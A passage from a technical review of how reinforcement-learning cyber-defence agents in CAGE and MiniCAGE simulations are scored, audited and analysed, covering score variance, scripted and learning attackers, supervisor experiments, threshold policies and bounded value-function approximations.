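Rice and colleagues switched these checks off. H-MARL Expert then sent about 146 extra Restores per episode to busy agents. The simulator discarded all of them, but the defender's loss rose from 136.43 to 282.41. In all 100 episodes, the simulator carried out the same actions at every step with and without the check, and the network had exactly the same history, although the loss more than doubled. KEEP lost 99.58 more points without its check, and the charge accounted for the whole increase, within the margin of error.

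A score also depends on luck. KEEP's policy gives each action a probability and draws one at random using those probabilities. The official evaluation script fixes the random seed for the simulated network but not for these draws. Rice and colleagues repeated the same 100 scenarios with different draws and estimated that the draws cause 88.9% of the variance in KEEP's episode scores, with a 95% interval from 71.6% to 99.8%. The mean of 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points, which is larger than the 4.65-point gap between the first and second entries in the contest. Runs of the same policy differed by up to 14.9 points.

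Always taking the most probable action removes this randomness, but it lowered KEEP's score to −552.22. Retraining adds more variation. Rice and colleagues fixed faults in KEEP's training code, retrained it from three seeds, and got scores of −316.72, −218.71 and −189.97. Only one matched the released version. Two of the runs were still changing when training stopped, so some of the spread may reflect how quickly each network learned. Even so, the score of one trained network is weak evidence about the method that produced it.

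A policy can also be judged by the share of its responses that are correct, instead of by its reward, but that share depends on what "correct" means. KEEP's Restores were correct 45.6% of the time if "correct" means that the attacker held the machine, and 71.6% of the time if it means that the machine had raised an alert since it was last cleaned. The lower figure does not necessarily indicate poor defence. On average, the attacker held only 18.9% of the machines that KEEP could restore, and the best policy may act on machines that are probably clean, as in the one-server example.

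### A harsher attacker and a supervisor

All of these scores come from games against the benchmark's standard attacker. Rice and colleagues also wrote a second attacker, Wrecker, which uses the same actions but focuses more on damage. After taking full control of a machine in a subnet that it hasn't finished exploring, the standard attacker chooses to explore further half the time. Wrecker does so 5% of the time and otherwise chooses disruption. It also breaks into machines more quickly and keeps returning to those it already controls. Against Wrecker, KEEP's score fell from −187.32 to −1,115.65 and H-MARL Expert's from −136.43 to −842.76, about six times the loss in both cases.

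The audit began as an attempt to measure what a human supervisor adds to a learned defender. The supervisor in the experiments was a script that read the true state of the network, which no person could do. It ordered a Restore when the attacker held a machine, at most once every 32 steps for each agent. When the script sent its orders immediately, the simulator carried out 60.5% of the orders to KEEP and 35.8% of the orders to H-MARL Expert. It discarded nearly all the others because the agents were busy. When the script gave orders only to idle agents, the simulator carried out about 99% of them.

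Waiting until the agent was idle added 25.3 points per episode for KEEP and 27.6 for H-MARL Expert against the standard attacker, and 172.7 and 316.3 against Wrecker. Against the standard attacker, much of the gain came from avoided charges, which accounted for 11.9 points for KEEP and 20.6 for H-MARL Expert. Against Wrecker, avoided charges were a small part of the gain, so most of it came from Restores that were actually carried out and from the script not idling after a failed order.

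Against the standard attacker, H-MARL Expert scored 24.3 points lower with immediate orders than with no supervisor. Yet every order was for a machine that the attacker held, and the orders improved the score by 21.7 points if the charges are excluded. Someone who looked only at the total would have concluded that accurate supervision does harm.

Rice and colleagues had earlier drawn a mistaken conclusion of this kind. With immediate orders, the script recovered 48.7% of the extra loss that Wrecker inflicted on KEEP but only 14.0% of the extra loss on H-MARL Expert. They concluded that H-MARL's hierarchical design was harder to direct. When orders were held until the agent was idle, the script recovered 67.3% and 58.7%, which are too close to tell apart with confidence. Most of the original difference arose because H-MARL's agents are busy more of the time.

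They also tried having the script choose an order while an agent was busy, then delivering it as soon as the agent was free. Against Wrecker, this made no detectable difference to KEEP but lowered H-MARL Expert's score by 29.9 points, presumably because the situation had sometimes changed by then.

### Changes in timing and tactics

An attacker's behaviour is part of the transition function T, so a value learned against one attacker forecasts the return against that attacker. *SoK* measured what happens when the environment changes, and also reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025. It selected these from 1,603 search results, first by venue rank or citation frequency, then by topic, language and length. Two reviewers judged each paper against a list of eleven common mistakes, and agreed on 81.5% of the judgements before discussing the rest. The average paper made 5.8 of the mistakes, at least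 in part.

The review found clear cases of unaddressed partial observability in 20 papers and milder ones in another 20, together 60.6% of the 66 papers reviewed. Eight of these 40 acknowledged the problem but did nothing about it. Only seven of the 66 were about autonomous network defence, and the review left out multi-agent systems such as the CAGE-4 defenders, so the percentage describes security research in general. The reviewers also found that 36 papers did not fully deal with conditions that change over time, most often because they assumed that other participants, such as attackers, behave in a fixed way.

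Both experiments used MiniCAGE. In one, agents trained with a fixed order of moves within each step and then faced the opposite order. In the other, agents trained against one of two scripted attackers and then faced the other attacker.

| Trained on | Score in the same condition | Score in the other condition |
|---|---|---|
| Defender moves first | −17.2 | −72.7 |
| Attacker moves first | −15.8 | −21.0 |
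| B-line attacker | −19.0 | −104.1 |
| Meander attacker | −61.0 | −79.0 |

Real attackers don't take turns, but in simulation the order of moves can determine what kind of defence an agent learns. In Yawning Titan, Bates and colleagues found that agents trained on the sparse reward placed decoys on 99% of steps when the agents moved first, and restored machines on every step when they moved second. An agent that relies on placing decoys before each attack would be at a disadvantage if the attack came first. Something similar may explain the fall to −72.7, although *SoK* doesn't break that result down by action.

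The two publications differ on which order is the original. *SoK* gives defender first for its MiniCAGE tests, while Bates and colleagues describe attacker first as the standard in CAGE-2. Anyone comparing their scores needs to know which order each experiment used.

Varied training was only a partial remedy. Agents trained on a mixture of both attackers scored −79.2 against Meander, better than the −104.1 of those trained only on B-line, but their score against B-line itself was −40.2, compared with −19.0 for the B-line specialists. When tested on the mixture, the mixed agents scored −60.2 and the specialists −61.4, which is well within the margin of error. When the order of moves was random, agents trained on random order scored −24.6, while those trained with the attacker always first scored −18.3. The mixed agents may have needed longer training or some memory to identify which opponent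 they were facing.

### Attackers trained to exploit the defender

B-line, Meander and Wrecker are all scripts, and a script can expose only the weaknesses that its author happened to make it exploit. A capable intruder would study the defender, and in the one-server example it might learn to raise no more alerts than a clean server does. Quiet steps would then be no evidence of whether the server is compromised, but the agent would still treat them as evidence that it is clean. After two quiet steps, the agent's unchanged formula would put the expected cost of waiting at 0.02, down from 0.10. The true figure would still be 0.10, five times the agent's estimate.

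A learning attacker can find such weaknesses by trial and error. In *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025) evaluate defenders against learning attackers using the double-oracle algorithm. They start with a few defenders and a few attackers, play every pairing, and record the average results in a table. From the table they calculate a Nash equilibrium, which is a mixture of defenders and a mixture of attackers, each with set probabilities, such that neither side could do better by changing only its own mixture. They then use reinforcement learning to train a new attacker to do as well as possible against the mixture of defenders, and a new defender to do the same against the mixture of attackers. They add both to the table and repeat the process until neither side finds an improvement.

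If every added policy were the best possible reply, this process would end in an equilibrium of the whole game. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) points out that finding the best reply is intractable in a large network, so researchers have to use whatever policy training produces. Part of the difficulty is that a player may act on any combination of devices at once, and *CyGym* (2025) uses a learned Q-function to search for promising combinations. Such a test is therefore limited by the attacker's own value estimates, which can have the same faults as a defender's.

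Palmer and colleagues extend the method so that several learning algorithms can compete to supply each new policy, which allows different approaches to be compared within one game. Because the repeated training takes a lot of computation, they speed it up with potential-based reward shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step, where Φ is any function that scores how promising a state is. Over a long run the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. The agent's choices can't affect that, so the best policy stays the same. But the value of each state falls by Φ(s), so a shaped critic and an unshaped one assign different values to the same network under the same policy. Because Φ varies between states, shaping can also change which of two states has the higher value.

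*AI vs. AI* (Miles, 2024) reports results for a framework of this kind, developed by BAE Systems, that produces a weighted group of defenders. The measure is exploitability, the extra payoff an attacker gains by switching from its current tactics to the most damaging ones training can find. In CAGE-2, the framework reduced exploitability from 39.52 to −12.50. Miles takes a figure of zero or below to mean that the attacker could find no way to exploit the defence.

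The negative result of −12.50, however, calls for some caution. An attacker that found the best reply could never do worse than its current tactics, because it could keep using them, so a negative result means that training produced an attacker weaker than the ones already available. The defence may have become hard to attack, or the training may have fallen short, and the figure alone doesn't show which. The initial 39.52 is firmer evidence, because it records an attack that worked. An adaptive test can prove that a defence has a weakness but can't prove that it has none, which is one reason to pair such tests with a monitor for unfamiliar conditions.

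### What a score must disclose

Rice and colleagues checked the CAGE-4 leaderboard and the tables in four papers from 2026, and none of the five gave enough information for a fair comparison. One compared a team of seven defenders with results from the usual teams of five. Another reported that 61% of KEEP's recoveries and 71% of its own agent's were correct, without defining "correct". Under the audit's two definitions, 45.6% and 71.6% of KEEP's Restores were correct. The "±" after a score sometimes meant the spread between episodes, which is tens of points, and sometimes the spread between repeated runs, which in one case was 1.42.

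They ask anyone who publishes a score to state five things:

- the exact trained network and code version, and whether it is a released network or a retrained one
- whether the policy samples its actions or takes the most probable one, along with the random seeds, the number of episodes and the meaning of any "±"
- what the score counts, by which rule and in which scenario, including the standard of truth behind any claim about correct responses
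- which attacker the defender faced
- whether action counts refer to commands sent or commands carried out, with the number of Restores of each kind

Bates and colleagues recommend testing with a random order of moves and reporting the worst cases as well as the average. *SoK* recommends training at least five separate agents, and preferably twenty or more, because a single run may do well by luck. A weak attacker makes any defence look strong, so an exploitability figure should come with the attacker's training method and training time.

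A value estimate offered as evidence of safety needs the same disclosures, because it predicts the same score. It also needs the complete reward function that the critic learned from, including any constants, shaping terms and penalties missing from the documentation. Without this information, an operator who sees a value of +6.25 cannot tell whether the defender is winning or has already lost every machine.

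## When can the value function be worked out and read exactly?

For a small model with known probabilities, the value function can be worked out exactly, without training a critic and guessing at what it learned. Over a fixed number of steps, the optimal value function consists of straight lines, each corresponding to a plan that a person can write down. In one family of intrusion problems, a single number specifies the best policy.

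### Plans as straight lines

The one-server example already has two such lines. One is the expected cost of waiting, which rises with the belief b, and the other is the cost of isolating, which is constant. The value function at each b is the lower of the two.

The agent now has two steps. Waiting costs 5 at each step if the server is compromised, and isolating costs 1 and ends the episode. A plan specifies the first action and the response to each possible reading, for example "wait, then isolate only if there is an alert". On a clean server this plan costs 0.1 on average, because one time in ten a false alarm leads to isolation. On a compromised server it costs 5 for the first step and an average of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6 for the second, for a total of 7.6. At belief b the expected cost is 0.1(1 − b) + 7.6b, again a straight line. The pair (0.1, 7.6) is the plan's alpha vector. Every plan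 has one, because its expected cost in each hidden state is fixed and the belief only sets the weights in the average.

| Plan | Cost if clean | Cost if compromised | Cheapest when b is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait twice | 0 | 10 | below 0.04 |
| Wait, then isolate only after an alert | 0.1 | 7.6 | 0.04 to 0.12 |
| Wait, then isolate only after a quiet step | 0.9 | 8.4 | never |
| Wait, then isolate regardless | 1 | 6 | never |
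| Isolate now | 1 | 1 | above 0.12 |

After one alert, b is 0.109, and the plan with the lowest expected cost (0.92) is to wait, then isolate if a second alert comes. The agent takes the same action as in the one-step calculation, but the reader can now also see its next planned step.

Taking the lowest of several straight lines at each point always gives a concave curve, one that bends downwards. With rewards instead of costs, the agent takes the highest line, and the curve is convex. Hammar's (2024) KTH doctoral thesis, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, credits the general result to E. J. Sondik. The bend in the curve measures what information is worth. In the one-step problem, waiting at b = 0.109 costs 0.55. If the agent could take one free reading first and isolate only after an alert, the cost would fall to 0.37. On a straight stretch of the curve, where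 no reading could change the action, a free reading would not lower the cost.

For any fixed number of steps, the number of plans is finite, so the curve has finitely many pieces. But the number of plans grows very fast, and the example has 2 for one step, 5 for two, 26 for three, 677 for four and 458,330 for five. Most are never optimal, and a solver can discard them. With no fixed end, the curve keeps its convex or concave shape but may need infinitely many pieces.

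### One threshold for each response

Hammar and Stadler (2022), in *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, modelled a company network in which the defender decides only when to act. This is an optimal stopping problem, a long-studied type that includes deciding when to sell an asset or replace a machine. An intrusion starts with probability 0.01 at each 30-second step and continues until the defender ends it. At each step the defender reads three counts (severe alerts, warnings and login attempts) and either continues or uses one of a fixed number of "stops". The first stop revokes user certificates, the second blocks addresses that the intrusion detector has flagged, and the third closes the gateway, which cuts off both the intruder and every customer.

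Hammar's thesis restates the model with slightly simpler rewards. If ending the intrusion takes L stops, the defender earns 1 for each step of normal service, loses 10/L for each step of intrusion, and earns 50/L for each stop it uses during an intrusion. The only assumption the theory requires about these numbers is that the defender loses more per step of intrusion than it earns per step of service.

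Hammar and Stadler prove that some threshold policy is optimal for a defender with one stop. A defender with several stops has one threshold for each, and the thresholds never fall as the defender uses them up. Closing the gateway, the last stop, therefore requires at least as much suspicion as revoking certificates. This makes sense because closing it ends the episode and gives up all future service.

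The proof for one stop uses little more than the shape of the value function. Stopping at belief b earns b times a fixed reward, so the value of stopping is a straight line in b. The optimal value function is convex, and it never falls below this line because stopping is always available. If a convex curve stays on or above a line and touches it at two points, it must run along the line between them. So the beliefs at which stopping is optimal form a single interval. At b = 1, delay only adds losses, so the interval includes b = 1, and its lower end is the threshold.

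For several stops, the proof builds the value function one step at a time and shows that each extra stop in reserve adds no more value than the one before. The defender therefore loses the least value by using a stop when many remain. This part of the proof also requires that higher alert counts always be relatively more likely during an intrusion. An intruder who silenced a sensor would violate this condition, because unusually few alerts would then suggest an intrusion. Hammar and Stadler judged the condition reasonable after looking at measured alert counts, but they did not establish it.

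### Learning the thresholds

The theorem shows that thresholds exist but does not give their values. Hammar and Stadler wrote an algorithm, T-SPSA, to find them. It has to learn only one threshold per stop. It shifts all the thresholds in random directions, simulates one episode with those shifts and one with the opposite shifts, and moves the thresholds towards whichever did better. Because it can settle on a local optimum, they ran it from several starting points.

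The alert statistics were measured over 21,000 steps on an emulated network of 31 components running real software. T-SPSA trained a defender against each of three scripted attackers for 10,000 episodes, and the training was repeated five times. The defenders prevented nearly all intrusions, seldom acted too early, and scored close to an ideal defender that knew exactly when the intrusion began. PPO did about as well but took longer to reach that level. A classical detection rule with a single preset threshold of 0.75 did worse than T-SPSA.

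The results are good, but the test conditions favoured the defenders. Each defender faced the attacker it had trained against and was given in advance the number of stops (one, two or three) needed to end the intrusion. Each evaluation on the emulated network used only five episodes, compared with 500 in simulation. The defenders were more likely to act too early against the two stealthier attackers, whose alert counts mostly overlapped with those of normal traffic.

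Hammar and Stadler also tried HSVI, an algorithm that builds the value function from alpha vectors, but it did not converge in the time they allowed. The model has only two hidden states before the episode ends, but the caps on the three counts (600, 300 and 100) allow about 18 million readings at each step. A complete plan needs a response to every one. Having few hidden states is therefore not enough to make an exact solution practical.

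A companion paper, Hammar and Stadler's *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2022), instead looked for a threshold in a trained network. The PPO defender received only running totals of alerts and login attempts and the time elapsed, with no belief. It still learned a soft threshold, becoming likely to close the gateway once it had counted about 130 alerts. Severe alerts affected its decision most and login attempts least, and the threshold was higher for the noisier attacker. Over long periods, a running total is a poor substitute for a belief because harmless alerts add to it too. In these experiments, an intrusion began after about five steps on average, so harmless alerts had little time to build up beforehand.

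### A whole curve in numbers

Hammar's thesis includes a version small enough to plot the complete value function computed by HSVI. The defender can stop only once. The reward is 1 per step for service, −1.1 per step during an intrusion, and 1 for stopping an intrusion. As before, an intrusion starts with probability 0.01 per step. The defender sees a single alert count of at most ten, drawn from a beta-binomial distribution, which varies more than the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. The count averages 1.9 in normal operation and 5.9 during an intrusion, and the probability that it reaches ten rises from 0.2% to 17%.

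The thesis shows the curve as a drawing, but the parameters are enough to bound it fairly closely. A simple plan is to wait until a step brings ten alerts and then stop. This earns about 83.8 on average if the network is clean at the start and 0.42 if an intrusion is already under way. Those two numbers are an alpha vector, and the optimal curve cannot lie below its line. The upper limit comes from a defender who can see the intrusion, who would earn an average of 101 from a clean start (100 from steps of service and 1 for the stop) and 1 if the intrusion has already begun.

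| Belief that an intrusion is under way | Optimal value is at least | Optimal value is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.8 | 101 |
| 0.5 | 42.1 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 8.7 | 11 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Similar reasoning shows that the threshold lies between 0.993 and 0.999. Stopping immediately earns b on average, which beats the ten-alert plan only when b is above 0.993. Above 0.999, waiting is not worthwhile even if the next step would reveal the truth.

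The optimal defender in this example does nothing even when it is 99% certain of an intrusion. During an intrusion, each step still adds 1 for service and subtracts 1.1 for the intrusion, so delay loses only 0.1 per step, while a mistaken stop gives up dozens of steps of future service. These parameters are only illustrative. With the weights from the main experiments, 10 for each step of intrusion and 50 for stopping it, the threshold for a single stop could be no higher than 0.943, whatever the alert statistics. A reviewer who finds a threshold unacceptable can trace it to a particular reward weight and dispute that weight, which isn't possible with a critic's estimate of −3.

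### From a threshold back to the evidence

A threshold can also be expressed as the evidence needed to reach it. In the one-server example, the odds of compromise must rise by a factor of 12.25 for the belief to move from its starting point to the one-step threshold. Each alert multiplies the odds by six and each quiet step multiplies them by four-ninths, so two alerts are enough if there has been at most one quiet step, and three are enough if there have been at most three. An analyst could compare that rule with an existing playbook without knowing reinforcement learning.

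The translation depends on the alert statistics being right. Suppose a software update raises the false-alarm rate on clean servers from 0.1 to 0.3, but the agent's model is not updated. Each alert now only doubles the odds of compromise. After two alerts the true probability of compromise is 0.075 and waiting is a much better choice, but the agent still calculates 0.424 and isolates the server. Isolation would be justified only after four alerts in a row. The threshold of 0.2 is still correct, since it depends only on the costs. The mistake is in the belief, so an audit of the threshold alone would miss it.

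Hammar and Stadler point to two other limits. Their attacker follows a fixed script, and the defender learns when to act but doesn't choose which action to take. The number of hidden states also matters. With two, the belief is a single number and a threshold is a point on a line. With three possible conditions for one machine, the belief needs two numbers, and the boundary between waiting and acting becomes a curve. For a network of many machines, the boundary has too many dimensions to draw.

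### When the attacker or the model is uncertain

In 2017, security researchers at first mistook the NotPetya malware, which was built to destroy data, for a variant of the Petya ransomware. Many organisations responded as they would to ransomware, and the mistake delayed effective responses. Hammar, Li and colleagues (2025) use this case in *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* to motivate a defender that can revise its model while it operates.

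They describe the problem as a game in which the attacker tries to compromise servers and the defender can restore them all at a cost. With a single server, the threshold result holds in a stronger form: for any attacker strategy, at least one of the defender's best replies is a threshold policy. Both the threshold and the belief can change with the attacker's strategy, because that strategy determines how quickly suspicion should grow. The attacker sees all the defender's alerts and past actions, so it can work out the defender's belief. Under a further technical assumption, its best reply to a threshold defender is also a threshold policy, in which it attacks an uncompromised server only while the defender's belief is low.

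Hammar and colleagues also computed the value of the one-server game from alpha vectors. The curve is concave, as it must be when the value is a cost, and it peaks at a belief of about 0.35, below the point of greatest uncertainty at 0.5. Restoring a compromised server costs less in this model than restoring a clean one, so expected costs can fall as the defender becomes surer of an intrusion.

When the defender is unsure which model is correct, it keeps a conjecture, which is a set of candidate models with a probability for each. After every observation, Bayes' rule shifts probability towards the candidates that predicted it best. The defender then draws one candidate at random with these probabilities and looks a few steps ahead as if that candidate were true. In the one-server example, the candidates could be false-alarm rates of 0.1 and 0.3, each with probability one-half. If a server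 known to be clean raises three alerts in ten steps, the probability of the 0.3 rate rises to 82%.

If the true model stays fixed, the conjectures converge on the best-fitting candidates, even when no candidate is true. The defender can therefore become increasingly confident in a wrong model. In the example, if the true false-alarm rate were 0.2, the defender would settle on 0.3, the closer fit of the two candidates by the measure that Bayesian updating uses.

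In simulation, a defender choosing between two candidate attackers identified the right one after 5 steps, while a defender choosing between two levels of client traffic took 18 steps. When the traffic level changed at every step, the defender's conjecture never converged. The defender's costs rose with the error in its conjecture. On a model of a 64-server network, the method took about 7 minutes to converge with the fewest candidates and 195 minutes with the most, while HSVI did not converge.

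The method's performance guarantee is loose. If the conjecture correctly predicts the game over a lookahead of ℓ steps, the gap between the defender's cost and the lowest possible cost is at most 2γ<sup>ℓ</sup>/(1 − γ) times the gap for the simple policy the method started from. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a lookahead of one step, that multiple is 18, so the new policy could be much worse than the old one and still meet the guarantee. The multiple drops below 1 only at 29 steps, and the computation grows exponentially with the lookahead. The defender may do far better than the guarantee in practice, but tests would have to show this.

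For an operator of such a defender, the candidate models and their probabilities matter as much as the threshold, because each decision is only as good as the model behind it. The operator can at least read them, since each candidate stands for a specific claim, such as "clean servers raise false alarms 30% of the time".

### What the hardness results rule out

The trouble HSVI had comes from the problem itself. If the defender could see the true state, the time to compute an optimal policy would grow only polynomially with the number of states and actions. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that under partial observability the problem is PSPACE-complete over a limited number of steps. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, and with no limit on time. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this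 class, and at least as hard as any in the better-known class NP. Nobody knows a fast method for solving any PSPACE-complete problem, and most specialists expect that none exists.

The problem is harder with no fixed end and no discounting. Madani, Hanks and Condon showed in 1999 that it is then undecidable whether some policy achieves a given level of performance, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly for every POMDP. With discounting, rewards in the distant future count for almost nothing, so a solver can stop after enough steps to reach any chosen accuracy, though this may still take an impractical amount of time.

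These results rule out a general tool that quickly computes the exact value function for any network model. They concern the hardest cases, so some special cases may still be quick to solve exactly. Hammar and Stadler's model has no fixed end and no discounting, but a short argument about convex curves reduces the search for its best one-stop policy to finding a single number between 0 and 1. CAGE-2 has no known structure of that kind, so for networks like it the realistic aim is an approximate value function with a known limit on its error.

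## Can a large network's value function be simplified with a known error?

Belief aggregation replaces the value function over all beliefs with a finite table, and a formula bounds the table's error. Hammar and colleagues combine such a table with simulation at run time to decide when to restart copies of a service. A person can look up any entry in the table, but the table alone does not determine what the defender does.

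### From hidden states to a table

The defender first estimates its belief with a particle filter. After each alert, the filter simulates each of its guesses about the true state one step forward, weights the results by how likely they make the alert, and draws a new set of guesses using those weights. Hammar and colleagues use 50 guesses. In the one-server example, where one server in fifty starts out compromised, there is a 36% chance that none of 50 random guesses has the server compromised. If that happens, no number of alerts can raise the estimate above zero, because the server's condition never changes in that example. The risk is smaller in Hammar and colleagues' model, where a safe machine can become compromised at any step and the simulation keeps reintroducing the possibility.

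The method then groups the true states by features. One natural feature is whether each zone of the network contains any compromised machine. For eight machines in two zones, this reduces 256 joint states to four feature states.

Next, the method rounds beliefs about these features to a grid. At resolution 2, every probability must be 0, ½ or 1. With four feature states, this gives ten grid beliefs, of which four assign probability 1 to a single state and six assign ½ to each of two states.

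Value iteration solves this small problem. It starts with a guess at the cost of each grid belief. It then repeatedly replaces each guess with the immediate cost of the best action plus the discounted cost of the grid beliefs that may follow, until the numbers stop changing. The result is a table with ten rows, each giving a belief, a cost and an action. The base policy is to round the current belief to a grid belief and take the action listed for it.

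For the one-server example, resolution 2 gives the grid beliefs 0, 0.5 and 1. With costs counted over one step, the base policy waits at 0 and isolates at 0.5 and 1. Rounding leads to the right action after one alert, when 0.109 rounds to 0, and after two, when 0.424 rounds to 0.5. But two alerts and a quiet step give a belief of 0.246, which rounds to 0, so the policy waits at an expected cost of 1.23, although isolating costs only 1.

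### The error bound

A cell is the set of all beliefs that round to the same grid belief. Let ε be the largest difference in true optimal cost between two beliefs in the same cell, and γ the discount factor. The cost in the table is then within

ε / (1 − γ)

of the optimal cost for every belief. Each rounding can shift the cost by up to ε, and the calculation behind the table rounds again at every future step, so the errors add up to at most ε + γε + γ²ε and so on. If ε is 0.2, the limit is 2 when γ is 0.9 and 20 when γ is 0.99, the value that Hammar and colleagues use in their experiments.

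A useful guarantee can require a very fine grid. Suppose the one-server problem has no fixed end, γ is 0.9, and isolating still costs 1 and ends the episode. The optimal cost is 0 when b = 0 and reaches 1 by b = 0.2, since waiting even one step then costs at least 1. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1, ε must be no more than 0.01, so the rise from 0 to 1 must span at least 100 cells. An evenly spaced grid would therefore need about 500 cells for a single server, or about 5,000 if γ were 0.99.

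In a realistic problem, nobody knows ε, because calculating it requires the optimal cost of every belief, which would make the table unnecessary. An upper bound on ε can be found without solving the problem, but it is usually too high to be useful. For example, if each step costs at most 1 and γ is 0.99, the total cost can't exceed 100. Moving one percentage point of probability from one state to another then changes the optimal cost by at most 1. Even with cells that small, the guaranteed bound on the error could be as high as 100, which is the whole range of possible costs.

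The actual error is normally smaller than the bound. Li, Hammar and Bertsekas (2025), in *Feature-Based Belief Aggregation for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, prove the bound and call it conservative. It assumes the worst cell at every step, with all the errors in the same direction. In a treasure-hunting problem small enough to solve exactly, the error was below the bound, and the gap narrowed as the grid became finer. The bound is mainly useful in design, because it is smaller for features that group situations with similar optimal costs.

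Li and colleagues also prove a one-sided guarantee that may be more useful for assurance. If the defender interpolates suitably between grid beliefs instead of rounding to the nearest one, the table never overestimates the optimal cost. The cost curve is concave, so a straight line between two points on it never rises above it. In the one-server example, interpolating between a cost of 0 at b = 0 and a cost of 1 at b = 0.5 gives 0.22 after one alert, which is below the true one-step cost of 0.55.

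An interpolated table therefore gives a lower bound on the cost of every possible defender in that model. The average cost of any particular defender, measured over enough simulations, gives an upper bound on the optimal cost. A better defender could not lower that average cost by more than the difference between the two bounds, which can be calculated without knowing ε. Hammar and colleagues round to the nearest grid belief, so their tables are not guaranteed to give lower bounds.

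Another variant starts from an existing value estimate, such as a trained critic that takes beliefs as input, and stores only corrections to it. It adjusts the cost of each step by potential-based shaping, as Palmer and colleagues do with rewards, with the existing estimate as the potential function. If the estimate is already good, the corrections are small and vary little within a cell, so the bound is tighter. An inspector could also see from large corrections where the critic is wrong. However, the combined value function is no easier to read than the critic.

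### Looking ahead from the table

At run time, the defender compares all its available actions by simulation. For each action, it calculates the immediate cost from its actual belief, not the rounded one, and estimates the costs that would follow. It tries alternative actions over a number of steps called the lookahead. In the rollout that follows, it simulates more steps under the base policy, and it takes the cost of everything after that from the table. Hammar and colleagues average 20 simulations for each estimate.

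One step of lookahead is enough to correct the mistake in the one-server example. At a belief of 0.246, waiting costs 1.23 before later costs are added, so the defender isolates the server even though the table's action is to wait.

If the defender's estimates of the base policy's cost are exact, the policy with lookahead is at least as good as the base policy from every belief. The base policy's action is always among the options, so choosing the action with the lowest estimated cost can only match it or do better. But the estimates are approximate, because each is an average of 20 simulations cut off after a fixed number of steps. The guarantee also applies only to costs in the model, which may differ from costs on the real network.

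A second guarantee bounds how far the policy with lookahead can be from optimal. The bound is the error in the cost estimate times the same loose multiple as in the online-learning method with conjectures. That multiple is 196 when γ is 0.99 and the lookahead is two steps, so the support for lookahead comes mostly from experiments.

### The testbed

Hammar and colleagues ran eight copies of a service as virtual machines on two physical servers, with a third server as the gateway. They attacked the machines with scans, password guessing and real exploits, and estimated the alert statistics from 24,386 steps of 30 seconds each. Defenders were penalised for leaving compromised machines running and for restarting safe ones. The system was stable in the first scenario, but in the second, background programs started on every machine at step 200 and changed the pattern of alerts.

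This test used no zone features. Each of the 256 joint states remained separate, which gave 32,896 grid beliefs at resolution 2. A person could check individual rows of such a table but would be unlikely to read all of it.

| Defender | Time per decision | Cost, stable system | Cost, changed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart every fifth step | 0.01 s | 168.1 | 168.1 |
| Base policy alone | 0.01 s | 106.0 | 114.5 |
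| Lookahead 1, no rollout | 0.93 s | 34.6 | 38.8 |
| Lookahead 1, rollout 20 | 7.45 s | 23.4 | 23.6 |
| Lookahead 2, rollout 20 | 19.31 s | 20.1 | 20.9 |
| PPO | 0.01 s | 19.7 | 49.7 |

The base policy's cost was more than five times that of the best policy with lookahead. A reviewer who approved the table would have approved a much worse policy than the one that runs, and objections to particular rows might not apply to the one that runs. The costs don't show how often the two policies chose different actions.

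An operator could inspect the lookahead instead. It estimates the cost of every action, and these estimates, unlike a PPO critic's, determine the choice. Each estimate comes from simulated sequences of events, so a display could show some of the detail that a single value leaves out, such as how many of the 20 simulations had the database compromised. But the explanation is only available once the simulations have run, and the best setting used 19 seconds of each 30-second step.

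After the alert pattern changed, the best setting's cost rose from 20.1 to 20.9, while PPO's rose from 19.7 to 49.7. The lookahead adapted in 19 seconds, while PPO needed more than 30 minutes on the same hardware. The lookahead can use the old table because it simulates with the new model. Neither time includes the work of obtaining that model. At 30 seconds a step, the original alert statistics represent more than eight days of testbed time. Noticing the change and measuring the new pattern could easily take longer than retraining PPO.

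### Named features and learned features

Hammar and colleagues tested features in simulation on a line of machines where each compromised machine makes its neighbours more likely to be compromised. With four machines, a table based on two zones came within 6% of the cost of a table that tracked every machine separately. As they added machines, the time to build the separate-machine table grew exponentially, while the zone-based calculation remained manageable.

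They also used a neural network to learn the features. They simulated a simple policy that restarts a machine when the believed probability of compromise passes 0.7, and trained the network to predict that policy's cost from the true state. They then clustered the states into four groups by the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, and each group became a feature state.

The learned groups did about as well as the zones for small numbers of machines, but the zones had significantly lower costs for larger numbers. The zones were also easier to read, because an analyst can check a statement such as "some machine in zone 2 is compromised", whereas a cluster of hidden-layer outputs has no name. However, the comparison favoured the zones because they grouped neighbouring machines, and compromise in the model spreads between neighbours. A network with less obvious structure might give a different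 result.

### Results on CAGE-2

Hammar and colleagues count over 10<sup>47</sup> states in CAGE-2, far more than Le and Stadler's model has. They use the attacker's location, its current target and the arrangement of decoys as features, which gives about 427,500 feature states.

The grid has resolution 1, so each grid belief assigns all probability to a single feature state. Rounding a belief to this grid picks the most probable feature state and ignores the rest. Kaelbling and colleagues warn against acting this way, but the base policy still did fairly well, perhaps because B-line follows a predictable route. Lookahead takes the uncertainty into account again because it starts from the full set of particles.

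All costs below are for 100 steps against B-line. In the last column, the decoys stop working at step 20. C-POMCP is a search method designed for CAGE-2. The Cardiff entry is a PPO defender that ranked first on the public leaderboard.

| Defender | Preparation | Time per decision | Standard cost | Cost when decoys fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy alone | 8.5 min | 0.01 s | 15.2 | 61.7 |
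| Lookahead 1, no rollout | 8.5 min | 0.01 s | 13.3 | 58.2 |
| Lookahead 2, rollout 20 | 8.5 min | 14.8 s | 13.2 | 37.9 |
| C-POMCP | None | 1 s | 17.4 | 44.5 |
| C-POMCP | None | 30 s | 13.3 | 38.7 |
| Cardiff PPO | 300 min | 0.01 s | 13.7 | 57.5 |
| PPO, standard software | 1,000 min | 0.01 s | 280 | 341 |

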